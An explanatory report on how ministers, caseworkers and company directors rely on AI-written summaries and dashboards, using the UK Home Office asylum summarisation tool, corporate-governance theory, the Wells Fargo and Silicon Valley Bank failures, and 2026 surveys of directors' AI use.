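# Decision-makers who depend on AI-written reports, summaries and dashboards

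## What does a decision-maker see when AI has written the briefing?

Decision-makers mostly work from other people's accounts. A minister reads a briefing, and a company director reads a board paper. Until recently staff wrote both, but AI systems now write some of this material. An *AI-written account* is any summary, report, briefing or dashboard whose content an AI system selected, worded or computed. The *source record* is the transcript, log, data table or document the system used to make the account. Turning the record into the account involves a series of choices, and the reader sees only some of them.

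A British example shows those choices in order. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decides asylum claims and interviews claimants about what they fled. Interview transcripts "can extend to 50 pages or more", according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The ministry's Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns a transcript into what the ministry calls a concise summary document. All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by Open Rights Group, a digital-rights group that campaigns against the tool.

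Suppose the claimant is a woman who left her country after being arrested in 2022 and again in 2023. This fictional case follows a real procedure.

### From the arrests to the decision

By the time of the interview, the main record of the arrests is her memory. She decides what to tell, the interviewer decides what to ask, and an interpreter, if there is one, chooses the English words. A caseworker who later opens the file can see the questions the interviewer asked but has no record of those the interviewer didn't ask.

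Under the Home Office's interview guidance, the ministry keeps a typed transcript and an audio recording, and deletes the video at once. Interviewers should note signs of distress in writing, so the record includes the claimant's facial expressions only if somebody typed a description of them. The guidance also mentions long answers that the interviewer has summarised. *Claim asylum in the UK*, the government's page for applicants, describes the record as notes that the caseworker makes, and *Asylum interviews in the UK*, a pilot study on the University of Birmingham's website, confirms that the transcript is sometimes in note form and not fully verbatim. The 50 pages are therefore already an account written by a person. But the claimant was in the room and gets a copy, so she can object if the second arrest is missing.

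Next, the model produces a summary that includes some of the facts in the transcript and leaves out the rest. It works from a *prompt*, a standing instruction that someone at the ministry wrote to set out what a summary should contain. The ministry has not published the prompt, as Open Rights Group complain, so an outsider cannot tell whether the summary is supposed to include every date, every injury or only the "basis of claim". The caseworker sees the facts in the summary but gets no list of those left out.

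The ministry also chooses how to display the result. In the 2024 pilot, the summary did not show which parts of the transcript its statements came from. The designers left these references out to keep the software simpler, a decision the ministry could revisit, according to the evaluation. Some caseworkers reported that they saved little time because they had to search the transcript whenever they wanted to check a line.

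Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, object that asylum claimants can neither read nor correct the AI summary of their interview. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that only someone who already knows what the summary should contain can notice an omission, and that the claimant is the person who knows.

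The caseworker, not the tool, makes the final decision. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), the responsible minister, said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. Alsherif and Deen maintain that nobody requires caseworkers to check the AI's output against the original. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing the summary with it line by line, which takes longer.

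### What the model does with fifty pages

Open Rights Group identify the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024; Illingworth notes that no published government document names it. It is a large language model: a program, which developers train on a very large body of text, that computes how likely each possible next word is, given all the words before it. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

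To get a summary, the software feeds in the prompt and the transcript, and the model computes probabilities for the first word. The software picks a word, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the second. If *x* stands for the prompt and transcript together, and *y₁, y₂, … yₙ* for the words of the summary, the probability of the whole summary is

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

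The probability of each word in the summary depends on the transcript, the summary so far, and everything the model learned in training, taken together. Nothing in this calculation marks a word as having come from page 31 of the transcript. The program has no separate step for listing the facts and removing the minor ones. A prompt can ask for such a list first, but the model writes the list in the same way.

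Training does not fully close this gap. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) explained in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that most summarising systems of the time were trained to make human-written summaries as probable as possible, word by word, which "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful". A summary with one wrong name in forty words can still score fairly well. Today's systems are larger and go through further rounds of training, so the error rates from that time no longer apply, but developers still use the word-by-word procedure.

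Older software often produced *extractive* summaries, which copy sentences from the source. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) describes one such system, which uses BERT, an earlier language model, to predict whether each sentence belongs in the summary. Today's large models mainly produce *abstractive* summaries, which are written in new sentences, as *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) points out. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) traces this approach to models such as T5, which generate fluent text of their own.

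If the summary consists of sentences copied from the transcript, the caseworker can paste one into a search box and find the right page. A copied sentence is at least in the transcript, though it can still mislead if the summary includes "I signed the paper" and omits the next line, "because they hit me". If the model has reworded everything, a search for its sentences finds nothing, and an accurate paraphrase looks the same as an invention.

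GPT-4o can take in a 50-page transcript all at once. A library of country reports may be too long, and the usual technique is then *retrieval*. The Home Office's second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers typed questions by finding and summarising notes on conditions in the claimant's country. Software for this kind of tool usually cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and picks the handful of passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The model receives only those passages and writes its answer from them.

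A passage that the search tool does not retrieve cannot appear in the answer, however well the model writes. Retrieval also depends on the wording of the question, so a caseworker who asks about detention by "police" may not retrieve a paragraph about detention by the army. The Home Office says it designed the tool so that officials still have to open the full policy note. In the pilot, users reported that the tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. That figure measures user satisfaction, and users cannot easily notice when the tool has missed a relevant paragraph.

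### Words for what goes wrong

Six terms cover most of what can happen to the woman's file on the way to the decision.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the file |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A fact in the source record that matters to the decision and is missing from the account | The summary covers the 2022 arrest and leaves out the one in 2023. |
| Distortion | A fact in the source record whose strength, scope or meaning the account changes | She said "I think they were police"; the summary reads "police arrested her". |
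| Fabrication | A statement in the account that the source record does not support; often called a hallucination | The summary has her consulting a lawyer, and the transcript mentions no lawyer. |
| Faithfulness | Agreement between the account and its source record, whether or not the record is true | The interpreter misheard 14 May as 4 May, and the summary repeats 4 May: faithful, and wrong. |
| Factuality | Agreement between the account and the world | The summary adds the correct name of the police station, which nobody mentioned: factual, and unfaithful. |
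| Automation bias | The tendency to accept automated output and to discount, or not seek, information that contradicts it | The caseworker remembers hearing of two arrests, sees one in the summary, and writes one into the decision. |

Researchers who study summarising classify errors slightly differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which cannot be verified from the source. Its example of an intrinsic error is a summary stating that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine, when according to the article the regulator had approved it. Extrinsic hallucination is close to fabrication. Distortion is broader than intrinsic hallucination, because changing "I think they were police" to "police arrested her" removes the speaker's doubt without contradicting the source.

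In an asylum case, that small change can do damage. The Home Office's guidance warns interviewers that survivors of torture may use words such as "police" and "army" interchangeably. If the summary turns her guess into a statement, and she refers to soldiers elsewhere, a caseworker may see a contradiction that the summary created. Automatic checkers are poorly suited to catching this. FactCC, a well-known one, labels each sentence of a summary as supported or unsupported. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) points out that it therefore cannot tell a mild paraphrase from a complete invention.

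The term "hallucination" doesn't cover omissions. Both kinds of hallucination are unsupported text in the summary, so a summary that leaves out the 2023 arrest contains no hallucinations if every sentence in it is supported.

Researchers disagree about additions that look harmless, such as the police station in the table. Maynez and colleagues defended adding background knowledge if it is true and improves the summary; a sports report, for example, benefits from some knowledge of the game. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* takes the stricter view that outside knowledge is unwelcome when summarising a given text, even if it is correct and relevant. The stricter view is surely right for an asylum file. A model that supplies the police station's name adds to the claimant's testimony, and the caseworker has to judge whether that testimony is credible, partly from what the claimant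 does and does not know about her own town.

Automation bias is the only one of the six that occurs in the reader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. A caseworker who reads a flawless summary without checking it makes no error that day, but she may have a habit that leads to one later.

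### Summaries, long reports and dashboards

The asylum summary is the simplest kind of AI-written account because it has only one source record, the transcript. Anyone with enough time and access to the transcript can compare the two.

A long report draws on many records. Suppose the head of a caseworking unit asks an AI system for twenty pages on how claims from one country have changed over the year. The system, or the person who set it up, chooses which files to use as well as what to take from each. A single sentence, such as "claimants increasingly describe detention without charge", may be based on ninety transcripts or on four. The report's length suggests thoroughness but also makes checking harder, because a reader who doubts that sentence must first find out which transcripts support it.

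A dashboard shows counts and charts. To build one from interviews, a model might first label each transcript, for instance "detained by the state: yes or no", and ordinary software would then add up the labels. The woman's "I think they were police" has to become a yes or a no. The resulting percentage doesn't show her doubt, and a minister who looks at the chart has no wording that might make him suspicious. To check the figure, he would need the labelling rule and a sample of the files. A dashboard can also leave something out by having no column for it, which readers are even less likely to notice than a missing sentence.

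### When use becomes dependence

Many people read AI-written accounts without any harm to their judgement. The risk depends on whether they have *independent access*, a practical way to learn the facts without going through the same AI system. *Dependence* means relying on AI-written accounts without such access. Three tests determine whether a reader has independent access.

1. Can the reader reach the source record? A caseworker with the transcript on file can, and a minister with only a dashboard may not be able to.
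2. Can the reader afford to? The cost is mostly time, but it may also be expertise, or permission to open the files. Small costs matter: Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort.
3. Would the reader know when to? Nobody rereads everything, so something has to prompt a look at the record: a page reference that does not match, a person who objects, a second source that disagrees.

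A second summary from the same model is a poor substitute for that prompt. The two summaries may share a *correlated error*, the same mistake made by several reporters because they have a model, prompt or source in common.

An immigration judge can use AI summaries without depending on them. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that judges may use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot for case outlines, timelines and summaries of the evidence bundle (the documents the parties file), but their instructions forbid using it for analysis. A judge who reads an AI timeline before a hearing still has the bundle and must spend time on it at the hearing. If the timeline omits a 2023 arrest, the appellant or her lawyer will very likely bring it up. These safeguards can fail, because judges must deliver decisions within two weeks of a hearing, the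 backlog stands at 104,400 appeals, and an appellant without a lawyer may not notice what the judge has missed.

A caseworker who reopens the woman's file some weeks after the interview to write the decision can open the transcript, but may not have time to reread it. In the pilot, caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster. The Home Office gives this as a saving of 32%, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the record. This goes a little too far, because a reader who already knows the outline may get through the same 50 pages more quickly, and pilot users did describe the summary as a refresher. We can't tell which of the two happened from the figures, which come from caseworkers' own logs.

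She does worst on the third test. If the summary is like the ones in the pilot, it has no references, and the claimant, who would object, never sees it. The rule requires her to reread the transcript, so she depends on the summary only if she skips that step, for instance because she is behind on her cases. A colleague with the same tool may not depend on it. The Home Office checked for over-reliance by interviewing eleven pilot users, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but a caseworker who had missed the second arrest would have given the same answer.

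## How do boards and regulators oversee firms that supply their own information?

A company director who doubts a report on the company's branches usually has to ask for another report, written by the managers she is supposed to be checking, whereas a caseworker who doubts an AI summary can open the transcript. Bank supervisors have legal powers to examine a bank's files, but they too work largely from what the bank's own staff send them. Economists, judges and auditors have all worked on this problem, which is much older than AI.

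### Why a manager might tell a strict board less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) shows how making a board tougher can backfire. A board both advises the chief executive and monitors him, and it depends on him for facts about the firm in both jobs. He likes advice because it improves his decisions, but he dislikes monitoring because the board may overrule him. If he gives the board more information, its advice improves, but its monitoring also becomes more effective.

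The model has four steps.

1. Shareholders appoint a board with a degree of independence *I*, between 0 and 1. A more independent board finds it less costly to stand up to the chief executive.
2. The firm faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. The chief executive learns which group of projects is worth investigating. The board may not know this, and he decides whether to tell it.
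3. The board has time to investigate only one group. If it knows the right group, it learns which project is best; otherwise it learns nothing useful. It also chooses how hard to monitor, which in the model means the probability that it can impose its own choice.
4. If monitoring succeeds, the board picks the project. If it fails, the chief executive picks, after hearing the board's advice.

The chief executive's favourite project is a distance *g* from the one that is best for shareholders, and he gets a private benefit *b* from keeping control. *V* is the uncertainty (the variance) about the best project when the board has no useful advice, and *v* is the smaller uncertainty that remains after informed advice. Some uncertainty remains because the board knows he is biased and so keeps its advice vague.

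Solving the game backwards, Adams and Ferreira find that an uninformed board monitors with intensity *I* × *g*² and an informed one with intensity *I* × (*v* + *g*²). Sharing information therefore raises the chief executive's risk of losing control by *I* × *v*. He shares only if

(V − v) + I × v × (v − b) ≥ 0

The first term is his gain from better advice. The second combines a small gain (if the board is going to overrule him, he would rather it knew what it was doing) with the expected loss of the benefit *b*. When *b* is larger than *v*, he stops sharing once the board's independence passes

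I′ = (V − v) / (v × (b − v))

As an invented example, suppose *g* is 0.05 and *b* is 8. The model's formulas then give a *V* of about 0.083, a *v* of about 0.016 and a threshold of about 0.53. A chief executive shares what he knows with a board whose strictness is 0.4, below the threshold, but withholds it from a board at 0.8, so the stricter board has less information.

Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board, because the chief executive tells it more. They could also split the two jobs between a management board and a supervisory board, as German companies do. In the model, the chief executive tells the management board everything but keeps information from the supervisory board whenever *b* exceeds *v*. Adams and Ferreira conclude that making a single board more independent may hurt shareholders unless disclosure also improves.

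In the numerical example, sharing raises the risk of losing control by at most 1.6 percentage points, so the chief executive hides information only if he values control very highly (a *b* above about 4.2, when all the uncertainty about the project amounts to 0.083). Adams and Ferreira accept that it would be hard to test how much managers actually share. The chief executive in their model can only reveal what he knows or stay silent, but real managers can also give the board a true figure that leaves out most of the problem.

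### What the law asks of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law on directors matters well beyond the state. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors of Delaware companies must manage the company or oversee its managers, and they owe duties of loyalty and care.

Two Delaware court decisions set out what oversight requires of directors. The 1996 *Caremark* case concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after federal investigations into its payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate system for reporting information to them, and that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make them liable. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products led to three deaths. The Delaware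 Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's claim to go ahead because, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, although managers had received reports of contamination. Directors therefore have to make a real effort to get information about the company's central risks, but they don't break this duty merely because some information doesn't reach them.

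A second rule protects directors who believe what they read. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on any of these:

- the company's records;
- information, opinions, reports or statements that the company's officers, employees or board committees present to it;
- the same kinds of material from "any other person", if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

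H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, a page in an online law casebook, adds that directors' reliance must be reasonable, and that they cannot be expected to verify every detail.

Whether an AI summary fits this wording depends largely on who presents it. If a finance director drafts a board paper with an AI system and presents it as her own, the paper is a report from an officer, and the section sets no condition on how she wrote it. Her colleagues might still struggle to show good faith if they knew that nobody had checked it.

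A dashboard that an AI system generates and sends straight to the directors fits section 141(e) less well. The company's lawyers could argue that it is one of the company's records, but a summary of records is arguably a new statement about them. They could also argue that the AI system counts as "any other person". Section 141(b) requires every director to be "a natural person", whereas 141(e) uses the broader word "person", which presumably covers consulting firms and investment banks. It is much harder to argue that it covers a computer program. The program's supplier is legally a person, but it has usually never looked at the company's affairs.

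The legal protection for directors who rely on information presented to the company fits worst when a director pastes the board papers into a chatbot on her own, as some directors now do. The papers qualify for protection, but she relied on the chatbot's summary, which nobody presented to the company. A cautious company would have an officer adopt each AI summary before it goes to the board. Directors could then question that officer, although an officer's name on a summary doesn't prove that she compared it with the records.

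### Wells Fargo's 230 dismissals

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, had many reporting channels. Its managers set sales targets that many branch employees could not meet honestly, and some employees opened accounts without customers' permission. The fullest account of what the directors knew is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with the law firm Shearman & Sterling. The firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

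Some of the bank's staff had understood the problem long before. In August 2004 a manager in Internal Investigations, which looked into employee misconduct, wrote a report called "Gaming". The manager concluded that employees felt they could not meet their sales goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or eliminating the goals. The report went to the chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer, among others. Investigators later found no evidence that anyone sent it further up. A memorandum that December to Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the whole branch business, left out the report's contents. The bank announced in September 2016 that it would end the sales goals.

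The directors' main quarterly risk report typically listed 20 to 40 risks, but sales practices were not among them until 2014. The board's audit committee did receive a quarterly report of 50 to 150 pages that mentioned sales investigations in most quarters. From 2005 onwards, most sets of the committee's papers also had an executive overview, but sales conduct appeared in it only twice. A member who relied on the overview would almost always have missed the cases in the full report.

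In December 2013 the *Los Angeles Times* reported on misconduct at local branches, and two months later management rated sales practices a "High" risk. By February 2015 it had lowered the rating to "Medium". That April, Tolstedt told the board's risk committee that 93% of branches had acceptable scores for sales quality. Committee members thought her presentation was superficial and too optimistic.

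After the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank in May 2015, the risk committee asked how many employees in total the bank had dismissed over sales practices. The chief executive, John Stumpf, also told the people drafting the presentation that the committee would want such figures. One draft stated that the bank had dismissed about 1% of employees in its regional branch network over sales violations in 2013 and 2014. That figure was removed during a telephone call, and none of the participants whom the investigators interviewed remembered why. Judging by the emails, it was most likely removed because the branch business's risk officer, with Tolstedt's support, argued that it was unreliable. The head of Internal Investigations had defended the data and supplied counts of 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

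The committee heard instead that the bank had dismissed 230 people. That figure was accurate but covered only one investigation, which had begun in Southern California. The two annual counts add up to 2,522, about eleven times as many. Directors left the meeting believing that the total was between 200 and 300 and that the problem was mostly local. The audit committee received correct figures for 2014 and 2015 a year later. The board did not learn until September 2016, when the bank settled with two federal regulators and the City Attorney, that about 5,300 employees had lost their jobs over sales practices since 2011.

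The investigators thought Tolstedt and her risk officer probably held the number back so that they could deal with the problem on their own terms, a motive much like the private benefit *b* in Adams and Ferreira's model. But the withholding happened a level below the chief executive, and it involved reporting a selective figure, which the model does not allow for.

The directors' account of how managers misled them is also convenient for the directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) described the report as only nominally independent and noted that ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on voting, had recommended voting against all four directors who ran the investigation. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that the report passed over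 the board's central role. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice, so her side is missing. These are good reasons to be wary of the report's judgements about who was to blame, but much weaker reasons to doubt the emails and dismissal counts, which don't make the board look good either. The risk committee asked for a specific number in May 2015, did not get it, and could have gone directly to Internal Investigations, which had it.

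### Silicon Valley Bank's good ratings

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, had about $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. Most of its deposits were uninsured, and it had invested most of the money in long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was also Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, so this is another case of an institution reviewing its own work.

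While Silicon Valley Bank was smaller, supervisors judged its liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) from simple measures in its regulatory filings and from its own risk reports. Both looked reassuring because deposits were growing and the securities carried little risk of default. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains that neither was suited to a bank whose depositors were concentrated in one industry and might all leave at once. Each examiner typically covered several subjects, and examiners reviewed liquidity only lightly because the bank already had the top rating for it.

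The bank had failed its own stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a wave of withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* reports that it also changed the assumptions in its risk measurements so that the measured risk fell while the underlying risk remained. Management also did not give the full board adequate information, so both the board and regulators were relying on poor accounts of the bank.

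Supervisors got better information when the bank grew large enough to be given a bigger supervisory team. A liquidity examination with more specialists began in August 2021 and found basic weaknesses in every area it covered. Supervisors sent the bank six formal findings that November and three more in May 2022, on the board, risk management and internal audit. They did not lower the main ratings until August 2022. A memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, took more than seven months to prepare and never reached the bank, according to passages of the review quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. On 14 February 2023, staff were due to brief the Federal Reserve's board on the effects of rising rates and to refer specifically to the bank, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion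 on 9 March, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

Unlike Wells Fargo's directors, the supervisors had much of the bad news more than a year in advance. They were slowed partly by their own ratings. Their March 2019 letter told the bank that it still needed "significant efforts" on risk management, but they rated its management satisfactory that year and in each of the next two. The rating was a single digit, so it could not convey the reservations in the letter. When the new team took over, the old ratings had created a presumption that the bank was well run, and the team was reluctant to downgrade it within months without gathering more evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges the benefit of hindsight, and it is easier now to pick out the warnings that mattered. But the Federal Reserve's inspector general, a separate watchdog, also pointed out that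 examiners identified weaknesses and left the ratings unchanged until August 2022, as the ABA Banking Journal reported.

### Checking the controls instead of the work

Both banks had internal auditors, whose job is to give the board a view independent of the managers in charge. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine the wrong thing. They cannot watch every nurse, teacher or bank clerk, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling the work, such as written procedures, records and a committee that meets. Power called this the "control of control". Organisations learn to produce paperwork auditors can check, and a good audit result then reassures people about work the auditors never looked at.

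For most of the sales scandal, Wells Fargo's auditors did not audit branches themselves; they audited the team that inspected branches. In 2012 they concluded that sales incentives were adequately balanced, based on the documents describing the pay plans and without interviewing any bankers. In December 2013 they rated the process for detecting sales misconduct "Effective", again without interviews or a review of individual allegations. They were comfortable with that rating because the bank was finding offenders and dismissing them. The same dismissals would have been a warning to anyone asking why so many employees were cheating.

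The best objection to Power is that checking the controls can uncover a danger while the activity itself still looks healthy. The examiners who found Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses in 2021 were looking at stress tests, risk limits and contingency plans, which are all controls. Their colleagues had wrongly discounted earlier warnings about risk management, partly because the bank's financial results were good. Inspecting the work directly can also fail. Wells Fargo's inspection team visited every branch each year and watched and interviewed employees, yet the misconduct continued. The evidence is also biased, because audits that prevent trouble rarely lead to long investigations. Power's argument is strongest as a warning about what an "Effective" rating means. The Wells Fargo auditors' mistake was to check only whether the control worked, without asking what it kept finding.

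### The older counterweights and their price

Boards and regulators have long been able to get information about a firm from sources other than its managers' reports. They still rely on the reports because the other sources all take money or effort to use.

| Counterweight | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Employees outside the business line can open its files and report to the board. | Salaries, and some independence, since the auditors work for the firm. At Silicon Valley Bank they did not challenge management enough. |
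| External audit | An outside accounting firm tests the financial statements. | Fees, and a narrow scope. Wells Fargo's staff did not think the sales misconduct large enough to affect the accounts materially. |
| Inspection | The overseer's own specialists examine records and models. | Scarce experts and months of work. The 2021 liquidity examination of Silicon Valley Bank began in August and produced its findings in November. |
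| Direct contact with staff | Directors or investigators hear from people who do the work, through visits, interviews or a confidential hotline. | Time, friction with the managers who are bypassed, and trust that takes years to build. Of 11 former Wells Fargo employees whom lawyers approached about retaliation, three agreed to talk. |

Employee surveys are a poor substitute for the last of these, though they cost less. John Stumpf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, took comfort from good survey results while investigators were counting thousands of dismissals at the bank.

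Spending more on oversight does not help much if the new staff depend on the same source of information. Wells Fargo's board supported an extra $60 million for the central risk department in 2014, and by February 2016 the bank had more than 10,000 people monitoring risk. Yet for most of that time the chief risk officer learned about the branches largely through the branch business's own risk officer, who, on the investigators' reading of the emails, had argued for removing the dismissal figure. In 2016 the bank moved 4,100 risk employees from the business units to the central department. Its executives had disagreed about this move for years because business heads valued the freedom to run their own units.

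## How many directors, ministers and officials rely on AI summaries?

In surveys published in 2026, the share of company directors who use AI in their board work ranges from 40% to 92%. Much of this use is on directors' own accounts, where the company can't count it, so researchers have to ask directors about it. For ministers, the evidence comes mostly from interviews and freedom-of-information requests. None of the figures shows how many people depend on AI by reading its summaries instead of the papers.

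### Five surveys of boards

The largest survey, *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026), collected 777 usable responses in January and February 2026. The Norwegian School of Economics ran it with Orgbrain, which sells board software. The invitation reached an estimated 70,000 people. About 1% of them answered, and 57% of respondents use AI every day. Lang and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on AI adoption in Norway.

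Three American surveys also covered directors. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) describes a survey of 104 directors of US public companies by the publication Corporate Board Member and Diligent, another seller of board software. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covers about 600 such directors, and PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports their own use of AI. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) covers 531 "governance professionals", including chief executives and board administrators, but does not state how many were directors. OnBoard also sells board software, and its report ends with an advertisement for its AI product.

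Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), published jointly with the Society for Corporate Governance, draws on responses from 92 public and 14 private companies. The respondents are mainly people who support boards, such as corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | 717 Norwegian board members | Using AI in board work, even if only as an experiment | 73% |
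| Nolen | 104 directors of US public companies | Using generative AI in board work in the past six months | 82% |
| OnBoard | Directors, mostly American, in a sample of 531 | Using AI for board work in the past six months | 92% |
| PwC | About 600 directors of US public companies | Using AI in their oversight role | 40% |
| Deloitte | 73 secretaries, lawyers and similar staff at public companies | Not knowing whether their directors had used AI for meetings in the past six months | 71% |

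### Why the figures differ so much

Diligent's 82% and PwC's 40% are the hardest pair to reconcile, because both describe directors of US public companies in 2026. The wording probably explains most of the gap. Diligent counted anyone who had used generative AI for board work in the past six months. In *AI*, a post for the Society for Corporate Governance, Morrison (2026) lists common uses, starting with learning about unfamiliar technical topics and ending with summarising board papers. PwC counted directors who use AI in their oversight role. EIN Presswire's *2026 Corporate Governance Trends to Watch* describes PwC's previous result, 35%, as the share of directors whose boards had integrated AI into their oversight. A director who asks ChatGPT to explain a technical term before a meeting has used AI for board work, but she could truthfully say that her board hasn't integrated AI into its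 oversight.

The ten-point gap between Diligent and OnBoard matters less. With 104 respondents, even a random sample could be off by seven points either way. OnBoard also surveyed nonprofit organisations, some so small that a director also does the administrator's work. Of the directors in its survey who used AI, 53% had used it to write or tidy up minutes, which directors of large companies usually leave to the secretary.

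AI use is growing, but the measured rate depends on the question asked. OnBoard reports a rise from 69% of directors in 2025 to 92% in 2026. The 69% seems to be a share of all respondents, because a table in the same report shows that 31% had not used AI in 2025. The matching figure for 2026 is 89%, so OnBoard's comparison seems to overstate the growth. Diligent found a rise from 66% to 82% in nine months, and PwC found a rise from 35% to 40% in a year.

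Deloitte's respondents know what their companies allow and provide, which is little. Of the public companies, 47% do not expressly support AI in board work, though that is not the same as a ban. Another 25% permit it without providing a standard tool, and 8% make approved tools available. In Norway, only 23% of respondents have an organisation that provides AI tools for board use, and 82% of the board members who use AI use public services such as ChatGPT. A company secretary cannot see what a director does on a private account, so Deloitte's 71% "unsure" does not contradict OnBoard's 92%.

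Directors may also be reluctant to report their own use of unapproved AI tools. Nearly half of Diligent's respondents had heard of board members using consumer AI tools for board work. About 30% had used AI to summarise board materials, yet 96% knew of no case in which anyone had put such materials into an unapproved tool. Either almost all of that 30% used approved tools, which Deloitte's 8% figure makes doubtful, or some did not disclose that they had used unapproved ones.

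Orgbrain, Diligent and OnBoard sell alternatives to ChatGPT, so they gain if boards worry about directors using it. This is a better reason to distrust their interpretations than their counts. OnBoard, for instance, tells its readers there is a more than 90% chance that several members of their board put the board papers through a consumer AI tool in the past ninety days, but doesn't explain how it calculated this. If each of eight directors independently had a 50% chance of doing so, the probability that at least two did would be about 96%. If each had a 30% chance, the share that Diligent found for summarising, it would be 74%. Both calculations assume that directors act independently, but those on the same board probably share habits. Both surveys also asked about six months, not ninety days.

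Some widely quoted percentages don't measure use. *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026) reports that 98% of mid-sized companies have discussed whether to involve AI in board decisions. The figure comes from Board Intelligence, which sells board software and surveyed just over 400 directors and executives. The 98% includes 34% whose boards had talked about AI without proposing any specific change and 15% whose boards had left the matter to management. PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026) found only that 99% of executives think their board should use AI for oversight. Descriptions of who was surveyed can also change when others report the results. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Deloitte Survey Tracks Corporate Boards’ Use of AI* (2026) calls Deloitte's respondents directors, although most of them were secretaries and lawyers.

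### Trying a tool, using it regularly and skipping the papers

A director counts as a user in both the 82% and the 92% whether they tried ChatGPT once, use it before every meeting, or use it instead of opening the board papers.

The surveys are best at measuring whether people have tried a tool. The clearest figure for regular use comes from Lang and colleagues, who separated the Norwegian users by frequency. They found that 19.5% of respondents use AI in board work often, 37.7% use it occasionally, and 15.5% are experimenting with it. More than half of the sample use AI daily for some purpose.

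Several surveys also measured the use of AI for summarising. Among the Norwegian users, 40% have AI pre-read or summarise board materials, or about 28% of everyone who answered the question about use. Diligent's figure is similar, at roughly 30%. OnBoard's is higher, at 54% of the AI-using directors it surveyed and about half of all the directors it surveyed, though its category also includes other reports and documents. Across these surveys, between 28% and 50% of directors have used AI to summarise documents for board work. The share among all directors is probably lower, since people who are interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it.

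None of these results shows whether the directors also read the papers. Among Norwegian users, 79% named saved preparation time as a benefit, but that figure is as ambiguous as the time savings in the Home Office's asylum pilot. To find out, a survey would need a question such as "For how many papers at your last meeting did you read only the summary?"

Directors' worries about relying on AI are a poor measure of how many do. Dependency came last of the nine concerns in the Norwegian survey, with 22% choosing it. In PwC's survey, 35% of directors put overreliance on AI outputs among their top AI risks, but PwC asked about risks "from a board oversight perspective", and many directors may have been thinking of the company's employees. Norwegian board members were also far more comfortable with AI as decision support (53%) than as a decision-maker (13%), so some who would not let AI make a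 decision may still rely on it to choose what they read beforehand.

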